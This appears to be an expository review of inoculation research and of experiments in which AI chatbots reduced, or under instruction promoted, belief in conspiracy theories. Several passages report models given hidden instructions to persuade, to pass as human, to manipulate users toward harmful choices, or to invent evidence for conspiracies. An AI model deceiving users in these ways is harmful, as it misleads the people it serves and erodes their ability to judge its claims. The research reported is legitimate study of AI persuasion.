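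In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used this method to reanalyse five earlier experiments on inoculation. When the true and false news items were comparable, *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, made people more likely to answer "false" to all news, without improving discrimination. One of the original studies had shown participants three true tweets but left them out of its report. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes how four teams then repeated that study with more true tweets. All four found that the game reduced belief in false and true tweets by the same or nearly the same amount. It isn't clear whether players found the tweets less believable or only rated everything more harshly.

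Other evidence is more favourable. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that inoculation made misinformation seem less credible (*d* = −0.36) and real information slightly more so (*d* = 0.20). Real information would have lost credibility too if inoculation only made people suspicious. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at detecting false claims against climate action, without changing how they judged true claims or false claims in favour of it.

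*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden, found that the games improved discernment when they included exercises with feedback. That may be because players otherwise never find out when they have rejected something true. The dispute continues, and *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review of such games, cites papers on it from 2023 to 2026. The most likely explanation for the mixed results is that inoculation improves judgment on average, while the original games, played without feedback, mostly increase suspicion.

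That difference matters for an assistant because the user also judges its accurate statements about Apollo true or false, and this user already leans toward "false". Training that only strengthens that tendency would make the user more likely to reject the assistant's corrections along with the hoax videos.

### Inoculation against the assistant

Suppose a podcaster tells listeners, "Ask ChatGPT about the moon and it will say we landed, because its makers won't let it say anything else. It will tell you there was a rod in the flag. Any film studio could have put a rod in a flag." The first sentence is a forewarning, the second is a weakened argument, and the third is its refutation. Philosophers writing on evidential preemption examine whether such a warning justifies discounting what comes later, while inoculation researchers study whether people do discount it.

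McGuire's procedure did not depend on whether the belief it protected was true. After his experiment, he told the students that he had prepared the messages strictly as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence. One of his four truisms was that everybody should have a chest X-ray every year, and his refutations were meant to protect it in the same way as the belief about brushing teeth. When Fransen and colleagues tested all the truisms from the first inoculation experiment on 56 students, none still qualified as a truism.

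If McGuire's results carry over, listeners will best resist the arguments the podcaster refuted. These are likely to be the best-known ones, which an assistant is also most likely to give. A listener who asks about the flag will have a reply ready to the explanation that a rod held it out, but may have none to the point that the Soviet Union never disputed the landings. The advantage of using a new argument may not last, because listeners who have had a few days to think could find their own answers to it.

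McGuire warned against extending his findings to openly controversial beliefs. People who already know that others dispute their belief don't need a warning to defend it, so he expected supporting arguments to work better for them than they did for truisms. Most people who think NASA faked the landings know that others disagree. For them, the podcaster's accusation against the assistant may matter more than the forewarning.

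*Protecting Against Disinformation* (Boman, 2023) reports an experiment on a similar accusation, involving *astroturf* campaigns, which pretend to come from ordinary citizens but have a hidden sponsor. Among 534 participants, inoculation messages worked better than the common advice to say nothing about such attacks. The messages aimed to provoke *reactance*, the resistance people feel when they think someone is trying to manipulate them. To a user who believes an assistant speaks for NASA, it would resemble an astroturf group, and the user may be angry whether or not NASA is involved.

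### Banas and Miller's metainoculation experiment

In 2013, John Banas and Gregory Miller tested the effect of *metainoculation*, their term for warning people about inoculation itself. They argued that doctors, politicians and teachers sometimes need to overcome inoculation that their audience has received from less reputable sources. For example, a doctor may have a patient who has learned to expect lies about vaccines.

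The experiment challenged participants' beliefs with a 40-minute film clip promoting the theory of the 9/11 Truth movement, which disputes the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some participants first read a one-page message meant to inoculate them against the theory, either with facts or by criticising its logic. Others read a metainoculation message before one of these inoculations. According to Kitsch and colleagues, the metainoculation message explained the method of inoculation and encouraged readers to weigh both sides and make up their own minds. It didn't dispute anything in the inoculation.

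The inoculations worked well for such short texts. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) lists effects of *d* = 1.31 for the factual version and 0.91 for the logical one. These are several times the average effect in Banas and Rains's meta-analysis, even though a one-page text had to protect people from a long film. The metainoculation message made both inoculations less effective.

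Some protection survived metainoculation, but how much is harder to establish. O'Mahony and colleagues list a figure of 0.58 for metainoculation with either version of the inoculation. If that is the protection that remained, metainoculation removed about a third of the logical inoculation's effect and over half of the factual one's. If it is the size of the loss, the logical inoculation kept about a third of its effect and the factual one somewhat more than half.

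The result is troubling for an assistant because the inoculation was right about the attacks, and the message weakened it without offering any facts about them. "Think for yourself" is reasonable advice, but here it helped a conspiracy film persuade viewers. A podcaster can use the same advice to warn listeners against an assistant and sound fair-minded.

The comparison with the podcaster's warning is also uncertain. Banas and Miller's message described a method of persuasion, while the podcaster accuses a particular speaker of lying under orders, which should make anyone who believes it even harder to persuade. But their participants received only one page of inoculation and could not question it, whereas a user can ask an assistant for its sources or raise the podcaster's objection. The experiment in which people were warned that ChatGPT was biased before they talked to it is closer to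 the podcaster's case.

### People who already believe

Vaccines normally protect people who aren't yet ill, but the Apollo user already believes the hoax theory. McGuire also tried giving the defence after the attack, and found that it worked equally well. A refutation of the objections that students had just read brought their average belief to 12.31, almost the level of students who had read no attack. But these students had probably accepted the truism all their lives and doubted it for a few minutes, so the refutation only had to restore their belief. Someone who has believed in the hoax for ten years has a settled belief that the assistant is trying to change.

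Some researchers still hope for a *therapeutic inoculation*, which treats people who already hold the belief. In a two-phase experiment, Mason, Compton and colleagues (2023) found that inoculated participants had more negative attitudes toward conspiracy theories and scored lower on a measure of general conspiracist belief. That measure covers broad ideas, such as whether secret groups control events, so the lower scores don't show that anyone gave up a particular theory. Van der Linden told Newsweek that conspiracy theorists seem fairly open to learning about manipulation strategies. This is plausible, since many of them think they are already good at spotting manipulation.

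Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting fire with fire*, tried to use such people's suspicion of hidden plots by telling participants that somebody was spreading conspiracy theories as part of a larger plot. In the first study (720 participants), the message described an EU investigation which concluded that Russia, China and Iran had secretly spread conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants read only this message, while others read it before or after a text promoting those theories. The second study (1,077 participants) compared a similar message about climate change with an ordinary inoculation.

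The messages in both studies did not reduce belief in the specific conspiracy theories, but they did make participants more likely to believe that others were spreading conspiracy theories on purpose. The climate study's ordinary inoculation also increased this suspicion without reducing belief in the theories it targeted. A person can evidently learn that foreign governments promote a story about vaccines and still believe it. The two beliefs are compatible, because hostile governments can also spread true stories.

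Most attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs in the wider research have failed. O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that inoculation and teaching critical thinking worked better than most methods. One of the largest effects, *d* = 1.07, came from a university class on pseudoscience, while a class on research methods had no significant effect. Few of these studies deliberately recruited committed believers, and Douglas, Sutton and colleagues (2024) note in *Engaging with conspiracy believers* that little research exists on engaging with them.

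### When the assistant gives the warning

An assistant might warn the Apollo user that hoax videos often come from people who earn money from them. This may be true, but the user can reply that the assistant's maker earns money too and has more to lose by offending a government. The example message from Biddlestone and colleagues has the same weakness. It suggests asking whether "the real conspiracy comes from those promoting conspiracy theories", and a user who suspects the assistant can ask the same about those who deny conspiracy theories.

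As Butzer argued about evidential preemption, a warning gets its force from the listener's trust in the speaker. The user trusts the podcaster and not the assistant, so the podcaster has the advantage if each accuses the other of manipulation. If the assistant's warning has any effect, it may create the general suspicion that *Bad News* seems to produce, which would reduce the assistant's credibility as well as the podcaster's.

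Users can learn to spot a misleading technique even from an assistant they don't trust. For example, the assistant can explain that a film may show one odd photograph and leave out the hundreds that explain it, and the user can check the next film for this. They should also check the assistant's answers for it, because a censored assistant would leave things out too. If the assistant explains the technique only when discussing the podcaster, a user who notices has a legitimate complaint.

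## Experiments in which AI dialogues reduced conspiracy belief

Before 2024, researchers mostly tested corrections that were the same for everyone. Someone who doubted the moon landings because of the flag might read an article about moon rocks, which didn't explain the flag. An AI assistant can address the reasons a particular user gives. In experiments since 2024, conspiracy believers who discussed their reasons with a language model became noticeably less confident in their theories on average, and so did those with little trust in AI.

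### How the dialogues work

Most of these experiments use the procedure of Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which believers explain their theory, then rate their belief in a one-sentence summary of it before and after a three-round conversation with an AI model. The model receives the participant's explanation as the opening message, so its first reply can address it. A control group talks to the model about something unrelated, such as whether they prefer cats or dogs.

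The published materials for *Just the Facts* include the instructions given to participants and to the model. Participants read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental" and that the researchers wanted to see how people and AI discuss complicated topics. The model's hidden instructions told it to "very effectively persuade users to stop believing" the theory. A participant who suspected that someone had told the AI which side to take would have been right. The instructions didn't ask the model to say anything false, but it had to argue against the theory even if the theory was true.

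### The 2024 article and its corrected data

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024) reported the first two experiments. Talking to GPT-4 Turbo reduced participants' belief in their chosen conspiracy theory by about 20%, for example from 80 to about 64. The effect was still there two months later, and it appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Participants also became less confident in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

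These effects (*d* = 0.79 and 1.15) are large compared with those of earlier corrections, but the comparison overstates the dialogues' advantage. Everyone in the analysis started at 50 or above, so the ratings vary less, and the same fall in points produces a larger *d*.

The model doesn't seem to have persuaded people by making things up. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and 0.8% misleading, and found no liberal or conservative bias in them. The researchers hired the fact-checker, so a suspicious user might not accept these findings.

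In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while a journal looks into a problem. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers had told the journal about both problems. They said a corrected analysis matched the original results in direction, statistical significance and size.

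The researchers released the corrected data in September 2026. The screened samples contain 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and 2,044 of these 2,094 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original article counted 2,190 participants. The reduction in belief is still about 20% and lasts two months. A companion release contains corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, so the researchers evidently prepared a formal correction, but they don't say in their notes whether *Science* has published it.

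Other evidence suggests that the errors didn't create the effect. Nyhan, who helped start the backfire dispute, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### What happens when the AI can't use facts

*Just the Facts*, which appeared in November 2026, tries to explain why the dialogues work. In its first experiment, 1,290 people talked to GPT-4. The standard conversation lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6, and each of the other versions changed one feature of it.

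| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants expect a debate with the AI | 11.9 points |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 points |
| The AI uses no facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last version was clearly less effective. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it had to rely on stories and appeals to feeling. It told one person who thought the moon landing was faked that the theory was like a thrilling book. That person's rating fell from 83 to 39, but few others moved so far. Among people who started above 50, only 5.7% ended below 50, compared with 16.5% after the standard conversation.

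This version is the closest the experiment comes to a bare denial. If these participants had responded like the unsuspicious user in the worked example, whose belief fell from 70% to about 21%, their belief would have fallen much more than it did. But most believers already know the official account, so they learn little from another source that repeats it without reasons.

The AI made about 26 factual claims in a standard conversation, roughly half of them specific. In the version without facts, it made fewer than one specific claim per conversation. When told to be brief, it wrote half as many words, mostly by cutting friendly remarks, and kept the evidence.

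Costello and colleagues also found that belief fell further in conversations where the AI's first message relied more on evidence or cited more sources and experts. Building rapport, telling stories and appealing to empathy made no clear difference. These findings are only correlations, and some theories are easier to answer with evidence than others.

The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. So if telling people about the AI's persuasive goal had reduced the effect by a quarter, the researchers would probably have missed it.

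Costello and colleagues interpret the disclosure as removing the AI's apparent neutrality, but participants who read it were also given the usual statement that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental. These participants had reason to expect an argument, but no particular reason to think that a company or government had dictated it. Other experiments in which researchers warned participants that the AI was biased test that suspicion more directly.

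### How much one message can do

The second experiment in *Just the Facts* used GPT-5.2 and 903 participants, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, from 80.5 to 65.9, and by 1.4 points in the control group. Ratings therefore drift down slightly on their own, but this explains little of the effect.

A third group read a single message that answered their reasons for the belief, with no chance to reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. Relative to the control group, the message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 100%.

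Most of the change may therefore come from the assistant's first reply. By the time the Apollo user answers "You have to say that", the explanation of the rod may already have lowered their confidence. The rest of the conversation could still matter more for this user than for the average participant, because it lets them raise that objection and hear an answer.

Most believers still believed the conspiracy theory even after the full conversation. Of those who started above 50, 23.1% ended below 50, compared with 16.8% after the single message and 1.5% in the control group.

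### People with little trust in AI

Costello and colleagues tested whether the dialogues worked only because participants saw AI as an authority, in which case the dialogues would be of little use with someone who thinks the assistant is censored. They combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversation.

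The conversation reduced belief more in people who trusted AI more, by about 2.1 points for each additional point of trust. But even in people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, which typically means lower than that of about five in six participants, it reduced belief by 10.7 points more than the control conversation did.

A headline in Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) put this more strongly, quoting "It still works even for people who strongly distrust AI." The estimate of 10.7 points doesn't describe the most distrustful people. If the effect falls linearly as trust falls, someone two points lower on the trust scale would show an effect of about 6 points, still well above zero.

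In theory, a source should have almost no effect on people who believe it is controlled, unless they can check what it tells them. These participants may still have responded because their doubts were milder. Someone can give an AI a low trust rating without thinking it is forbidden to tell the truth.

Some of the AI's arguments also require little trust. Anyone can judge how hard it would be for thousands of people to keep a secret, no matter who raises the point. Belief fell somewhat more in conversations with a larger share of such logical arguments, and less in those with a larger share of moral and political judgments. This correlation fits the idea that people respond to what they can assess for themselves, although the researchers didn't randomly assign the kinds of argument.

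In the second experiment, the quarter of participants with the most support for their belief from friends and family lowered that belief by 7.3 points more than the control group. Nguyen's account of echo chambers suggests that people whose friends share a belief should be especially hard to persuade. Having heard many counterarguments before made no measurable difference, but people who considered those arguments weak changed less, perhaps because they expected the AI's arguments to be weak too.

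The effect may also depend on the theory's topic, although a controlled comparison in the second experiment found no significant difference between topics. Across both experiments, belief fell most among people who thought the moon landing was a hoax, by an average of about 20.6 points, followed by people who thought the US government was involved in the attacks of 11 September 2001, at 17.5. Belief rose by 5.6 points among 14 people who believed that COVID-19 vaccines cause widespread serious harm, but that group is far too small to establish a backfire effect.

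The effect also seems to depend on how true the theory is. When the researchers counted only beliefs that a web-searching model had judged false or mostly false, the standard conversation in the first experiment lowered belief by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 for all beliefs (after adjusting for starting belief). The fall must therefore have been much smaller for beliefs with more truth in them. This is reassuring, because the AI had hidden instructions to argue just as hard against those beliefs.

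### What unpersuaded participants said

Of the 1,058 people in the first experiment who talked to an AI that could use facts and then explained their reaction, 474 (about 45%) were at least as confident in their theory as before. Apart from the complaints about missing sources and an "official story", some said the AI didn't engage with their points. One wrote, "I have zero trust in AI". Others wrongly thought the AI had agreed with them.

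Using facts made the AI much better at changing beliefs about the world, but participants complained of bias or distrust about as often when it used facts as when it didn't. The comparison included only 116 people from the version without facts, so it could have missed a modest drop in complaints.

About 15% of the participants whose belief had fallen also criticized the AI at least once. Most of them had moved by 20 points or less. So when a user accuses an assistant of bias, the assistant can't conclude that its evidence has had no effect.

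### Believing that the AI is a person

If the arguments themselves reduce conspiracy belief, they should do so no matter who seems to deliver them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. Some of them thought they were talking to a human expert when a language model was writing the messages. Their belief in conspiracies fell about as much as that of people who knew they were talking to an AI. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, concludes that the conversations persuade people through the quality of their arguments.

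*Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs* reports an experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories that had a different result. The 554 participants started at about 84 on the belief scale. Belief fell by 12.9 points when the messages seemed to come from a human and by 7.1 when participants knew they came from an AI, while it rose by 0.8 in the control group. Knowing that the messages came from an AI therefore seems to have reduced the effect by almost half.

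Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. This difference statistically accounted for 3.9 of the 6.1 points that separated the two groups after adjusting for starting belief. Whether participants felt the AI was trying to limit their freedom explained little of the gap. This is the more worrying of the two studies for assistants responding to users who suspect censorship, because it suggests that an assistant can lose much of its influence by seeming to take sides.

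But the label was probably not the only difference. The researchers used a second prompt to make messages sound human. It told a model to write conversationally, add small mistakes and leave out praise and rhetorical questions. Readers may have preferred that style. And people who have just changed their minds may describe whoever persuaded them as neutral, so persuasion could partly explain the neutrality ratings.

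People may also be unusually ready to suspect an official line on COVID-19. That could explain why the two studies' results differ, but neither study tested it. An honest assistant can't pretend to be a person, though it might use the plainer style if that turns out to be what helped.

### Election fraud, prejudice and breaking news

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested AI dialogues on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The AI answered each participant's particular claim, tailoring its arguments to the information they gave in one version and to their values in another. The two versions were equally effective, and both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The people who had believed most strongly in the fraud changed most.

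The comparison with a simple statement is valuable because it shows how giving reasons compares with a bare denial on a subject where many people distrust the media and technology companies. It would have been more valuable if the researchers had asked participants whether they thought the AI was free to agree with them.

AI dialogues can also reduce conspiracy beliefs tied to prejudice. In an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, those who discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up believing it substantially less than people in two control groups. Participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to see them more favourably.

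All these theories had been around for years, so the models could draw on a large written record. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 US adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Participants who suspected a conspiracy had a five-turn conversation with a model. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that the researchers have shown that chatbots can counter such theories while they are still emerging.

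Breaking news is a harder test of an assistant's honesty. An assistant without current information may confidently deny something true, as ChatGPT did after the killing of Charlie Kirk. Early reports are also often wrong. A user who gets a firm denial and later reads a different account has good reason to trust the next denial less.

### Volunteers and the effect of reflection

Participants in these studies may be easier to persuade than people who accuse an assistant of censorship, because they volunteered for online research and then stayed for a conversation with an AI. In *Just the Facts*, 56% of participants had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over, and participants were less religious than the general population. Costello and colleagues accept that the most committed believers may be missing, but they point out that people signed up without knowing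 the study concerned conspiracy theories, and that few left once they found out.

That answers part of the objection. People who think every chatbot is a government mouthpiece may still avoid such studies, or may close the window at the first denial when using an assistant at home. An experiment that analyses only people who finish the conversation can't measure how often others quit early outside the study.

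Most of these studies also share authors, so the Dartmouth experiments and the COVID-19 study, which a different group conducted, are especially useful. The effects in *Just the Facts* are clear, but the researchers measured them immediately after the conversation. The evidence that belief stays lower for two months comes from the first of the 2024 experiments.

Another objection is that people may become less convinced simply because somebody asks them to think. Asking people why they believe a conspiracy theory and what reservations they have does tend to reduce their conviction, and a chatbot that only asks probing questions about their reasons can do the same. Such reflection seems to have less effect on people who say the belief's accuracy matters to them, or who tend to see conspiracies in many events.

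Reflection is unlikely to explain most of the effect of the dialogues. In the standard procedure, participants write out their reasons before they first rate the belief, so the measured drop excludes any softening from the writing. In one version of the first *Just the Facts* experiment, participants rated the belief first and wrote out their evidence afterwards. If reflection had a strong effect, their belief should have fallen further than in the standard version, but it fell by 10.3 points, which was no more. Participants who talked to the AI that used no facts also had plenty of time to think, and their belief fell little.

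Unlike an argument, a question makes no claim that a suspicious user could dismiss as dictated by the assistant's maker, although the user may recognise a leading question as a disguised argument.

### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

A suspicious user might object to this research that an AI's ability to change minds is not evidence that it is right. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) strongly supports this objection. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against it.

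The first three experiments used GPT-4o. In one, the researchers had removed the model's safeguards, in another they used the standard model, and in the third they told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards but gave them explicit permission to invent evidence. The average changes in belief were as follows:

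| Model | Told to argue against the theory | Told to argue for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

When told to argue for a theory, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The other three newer models mostly followed the instruction. When they promoted a theory, a fact-checking model rated as false 41% of Claude's relevant claims, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's.

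Participants couldn't tell an honest AI from a dishonest one by how biased it seemed. In the first experiment, they rated the AI that promoted a conspiracy theory and the one that argued against it as almost equally biased. They also thought the one promoting the theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information. Across all four experiments combined, participants rated the AI slightly better overall when it argued against the theory, but the difference was too small to help anyone detect a lie.

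Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and did not significantly change how effectively it argued against them. The drop came partly from conversations in which the model began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. So the truth does have an advantage when a model has to stick to the evidence. But the model could still increase belief in conspiracy theories, because a model can mislead by choosing which accurate statements to mention. When standard GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy theory, belief still rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations whose claims were most accurate.

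Checking each claim doesn't solve the problem that the assistant chooses its own evidence. The assistant can reduce this worry by volunteering the strongest points on the other side, but only if the user has an independent way to judge whether they are the strongest.

After GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before the AI promoted the theory. In one case, standard GPT-4o raised a participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour from 49 to 99, and the correction lowered it to 10. But the participants had been unsure of their theories to begin with, so the result doesn't show that long-standing believers would respond the same way.

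Participants' trust in generative AI rose by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale after GPT-4o without safeguards argued against their theories, and by 0.52 points after it argued for them. This is some evidence that an assistant can contradict people without losing their trust, at least if they aren't yet committed to the belief.

People who trusted AI less were harder to persuade. This gave them some protection from an AI that lied to them, but it also made them slower to accept a sound correction. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade than occasional users, and political identity made no reliable difference.

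## Experiments that told people the assistant was biased

Participants in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's experiments read that the AI was neutral before they talked to it. A user who thinks an assistant is censored believes the opposite, so those experiments could overstate how well evidence would persuade such a user. Researchers can test this by telling some people beforehand that the AI is biased.

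### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs about the economy that most academic economists reject. The beliefs were that the government should balance its budget as a household does, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen, that trade deficits make the country lose factories and jobs, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that buying American-made goods makes the country richer. Participants rated how strongly they held the belief from 0 to 4, and anyone who switched to the economists' view scored 0.

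Participants then discussed one belief with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The model was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without inventing evidence. The full prompt, which appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, also included an instruction to try to pass for a human, although participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT.

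Participants were randomly assigned to groups before the conversation. One group saw only a waiting screen. Another read a general caution that AI systems keep some biases despite their makers' efforts, and that users should treat the answers as helpful tools. A third group read that ChatGPT had learned from text that leaned toward the party they opposed, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones.

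The fourth group read a stronger version of this warning that included facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Participants also saw a real photograph of Altman with a leading politician from the other party. Using only true facts about Altman, the researchers could make the same company look like an opponent to either party.

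| Warning before the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| General caution | about 1.17 |
| ChatGPT leans toward the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning, which said that ChatGPT's maker supported the reader's political opponents, reduced the effect by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. People who read it still moved almost three-quarters as far as people who read no warning. It reduced complete changes of mind by a larger share. Among people who had strongly agreed with the belief, 34.4% of those who read no warning ended up rejecting it, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest one.

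The true loss may be somewhat larger than 28%. Everyone in the experiment heard the economists' case, so nobody knows how far the ratings would have fallen without it, and ratings often fall on their own when researchers select people for agreeing with something. If 0.2 points of each fall would have happened anyway, the conversation's real effect dropped from 1.00 to 0.66, a loss of 34%. Between 20% and 24% of participants also couldn't correctly recall afterwards which bias, if any, they had read about. But even if the warning affected only the people who remembered it, the conversation still had more than half of its effect on them.

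The loss didn't depend noticeably on party, strength of partisanship or earlier trust in AI. Surprisingly, it also appeared whether or not the belief matched the participant's party. A Republican who supports rent control and reads that ChatGPT leans left should expect it to defend rent control. If it argues against rent control instead, it goes against the expected bias, and speakers who did that in Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's experiment were more persuasive. Perhaps these participants had come to see ChatGPT as belonging to the other side without working out what a left-wing source would say about rents.

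### Warned participants argued more

A warning could work by making people stop paying attention. To test this, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another model, GPT-5 mini, read the conversations two at a time and pick the participant who argued more. They used about 60 comparisons per conversation to score each of 2,010 participants. They scored dismissiveness the same way and counted how many words people wrote.

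People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than those who had read none. They showed little sign of giving up on the conversation or dismissing the AI's arguments, although the method measured dismissiveness less reliably.

These participants behaved more like people defending their view against an opponent than like people who thought ChatGPT's statements were worthless, who would have little reason to argue. The researchers suggest that party loyalty drove them to look for counterarguments. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that a combative user has stopped listening. It shouldn't treat the extra arguing as progress either, since the people who argued more also changed their minds less.

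People who read the strongest version of the warning also found the AI less persuasive (*d* = −0.31) and were less willing to let it challenge their opinions again (*d* = −0.20). Their general trust in chatbots fell slightly (*d* = −0.10). A user may therefore accept part of a correction and still be less likely to return for another.

### Warnings about the AI's aim

The general caution about bias had almost no effect, but a different general warning had a large one. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political question with an AI that usually argued against their position. Some first read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise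 one side of an issue. Reading this reduced the change in opinion by 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take made no further difference.

Neither general warning said which way the AI leaned. But the one that failed described a product whose makers were trying to fix its faults, while the one that worked said the AI might be trying to influence the reader. The topics differed too. Orchinik and Rand chose political questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, and they note that their warning may work differently on factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

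In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) told people far more about what the AI was doing. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. With no label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no difference, probably because almost everyone already knew. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it had to defend and an order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points.

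These participants also rated the conversation as more manipulative and mentally argued against the chatbot more, but they were not significantly angrier. They found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported heavier penalties for the campaign.

This result seems to conflict with *Just the Facts*, where disclosing the AI's persuasive aim had no clear effect. But those participants had also read that the AI was neutral, while the British participants learned that a campaign had told the chatbot what to argue and instructed it to hide its purpose. People may resent a hidden attempt to persuade them even if they would accept an open one.

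### Marking the manipulative sentences

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) warned people during their conversation with an AI. The 488 participants asked for advice on an everyday question, and the AI had secret instructions to steer them toward something harmful, such as risky financial decisions if they asked about managing money. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, false scarcity and appeals to authority.

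Half the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the AI's third reply, the others saw a notice that the AI could be manipulative, and from then on a small tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. If they clicked on a reply, the program highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might affect them and suggested a hidden purpose it could serve.

Participants without the tags moved 15.3 points toward the AI's goal on a 100-point scale, while those with the tags moved 3.3 points. The tags also lowered trust in the AI's good intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

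The tags were unusually reliable because the AI planned its tactics before writing and the program read them from that plan. When the researchers had a language model detect the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human judges was rarely better than chance. The two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. Neither a podcaster who says that an assistant manipulates people nor a user who tries to spot the manipulation unaided has access to such a plan.

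Smith and colleagues also classified 1,927 messages from the people who saw the tags. In 40.5% of them, the participant carried on with the conversation, and in 28.4% they disputed what the AI had said. They challenged its motives in only 4.6%, even though the program had told them it was manipulating them. The Apollo user's "You have to say that" is this kind of challenge, which is uncommon even among people with good grounds for it. The more often participants challenged the AI's motives, the less their beliefs changed in either direction. But nobody assigned them to challenge the AI, so those who did it more may have held firmer views to begin with.

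### Noticing a slant without a warning

Some people suspect bias without being warned about it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 that took a liberal, conservative or neutral position, without telling them that it might be biased. In one task, participants formed opinions on obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. In another, they played a mayor dividing money among schools, welfare, public safety and veterans.

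The biased models influenced even people from the opposing party. After talking to the conservative model, for example, Democrats cut the share for education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the model was biased, 54% of those who had used a biased one said yes. These people had shifted about as much as those who did not notice the bias.

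This doesn't show that suspicion leaves an assistant's influence intact. Only 101 people noticed the bias, and Fisher and colleagues warn that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. They also asked about bias after the conversation, so some people may not have recognised it until they were asked. Others may have noticed because the bias was especially strong in their conversations. A randomly assigned warning avoids these problems.

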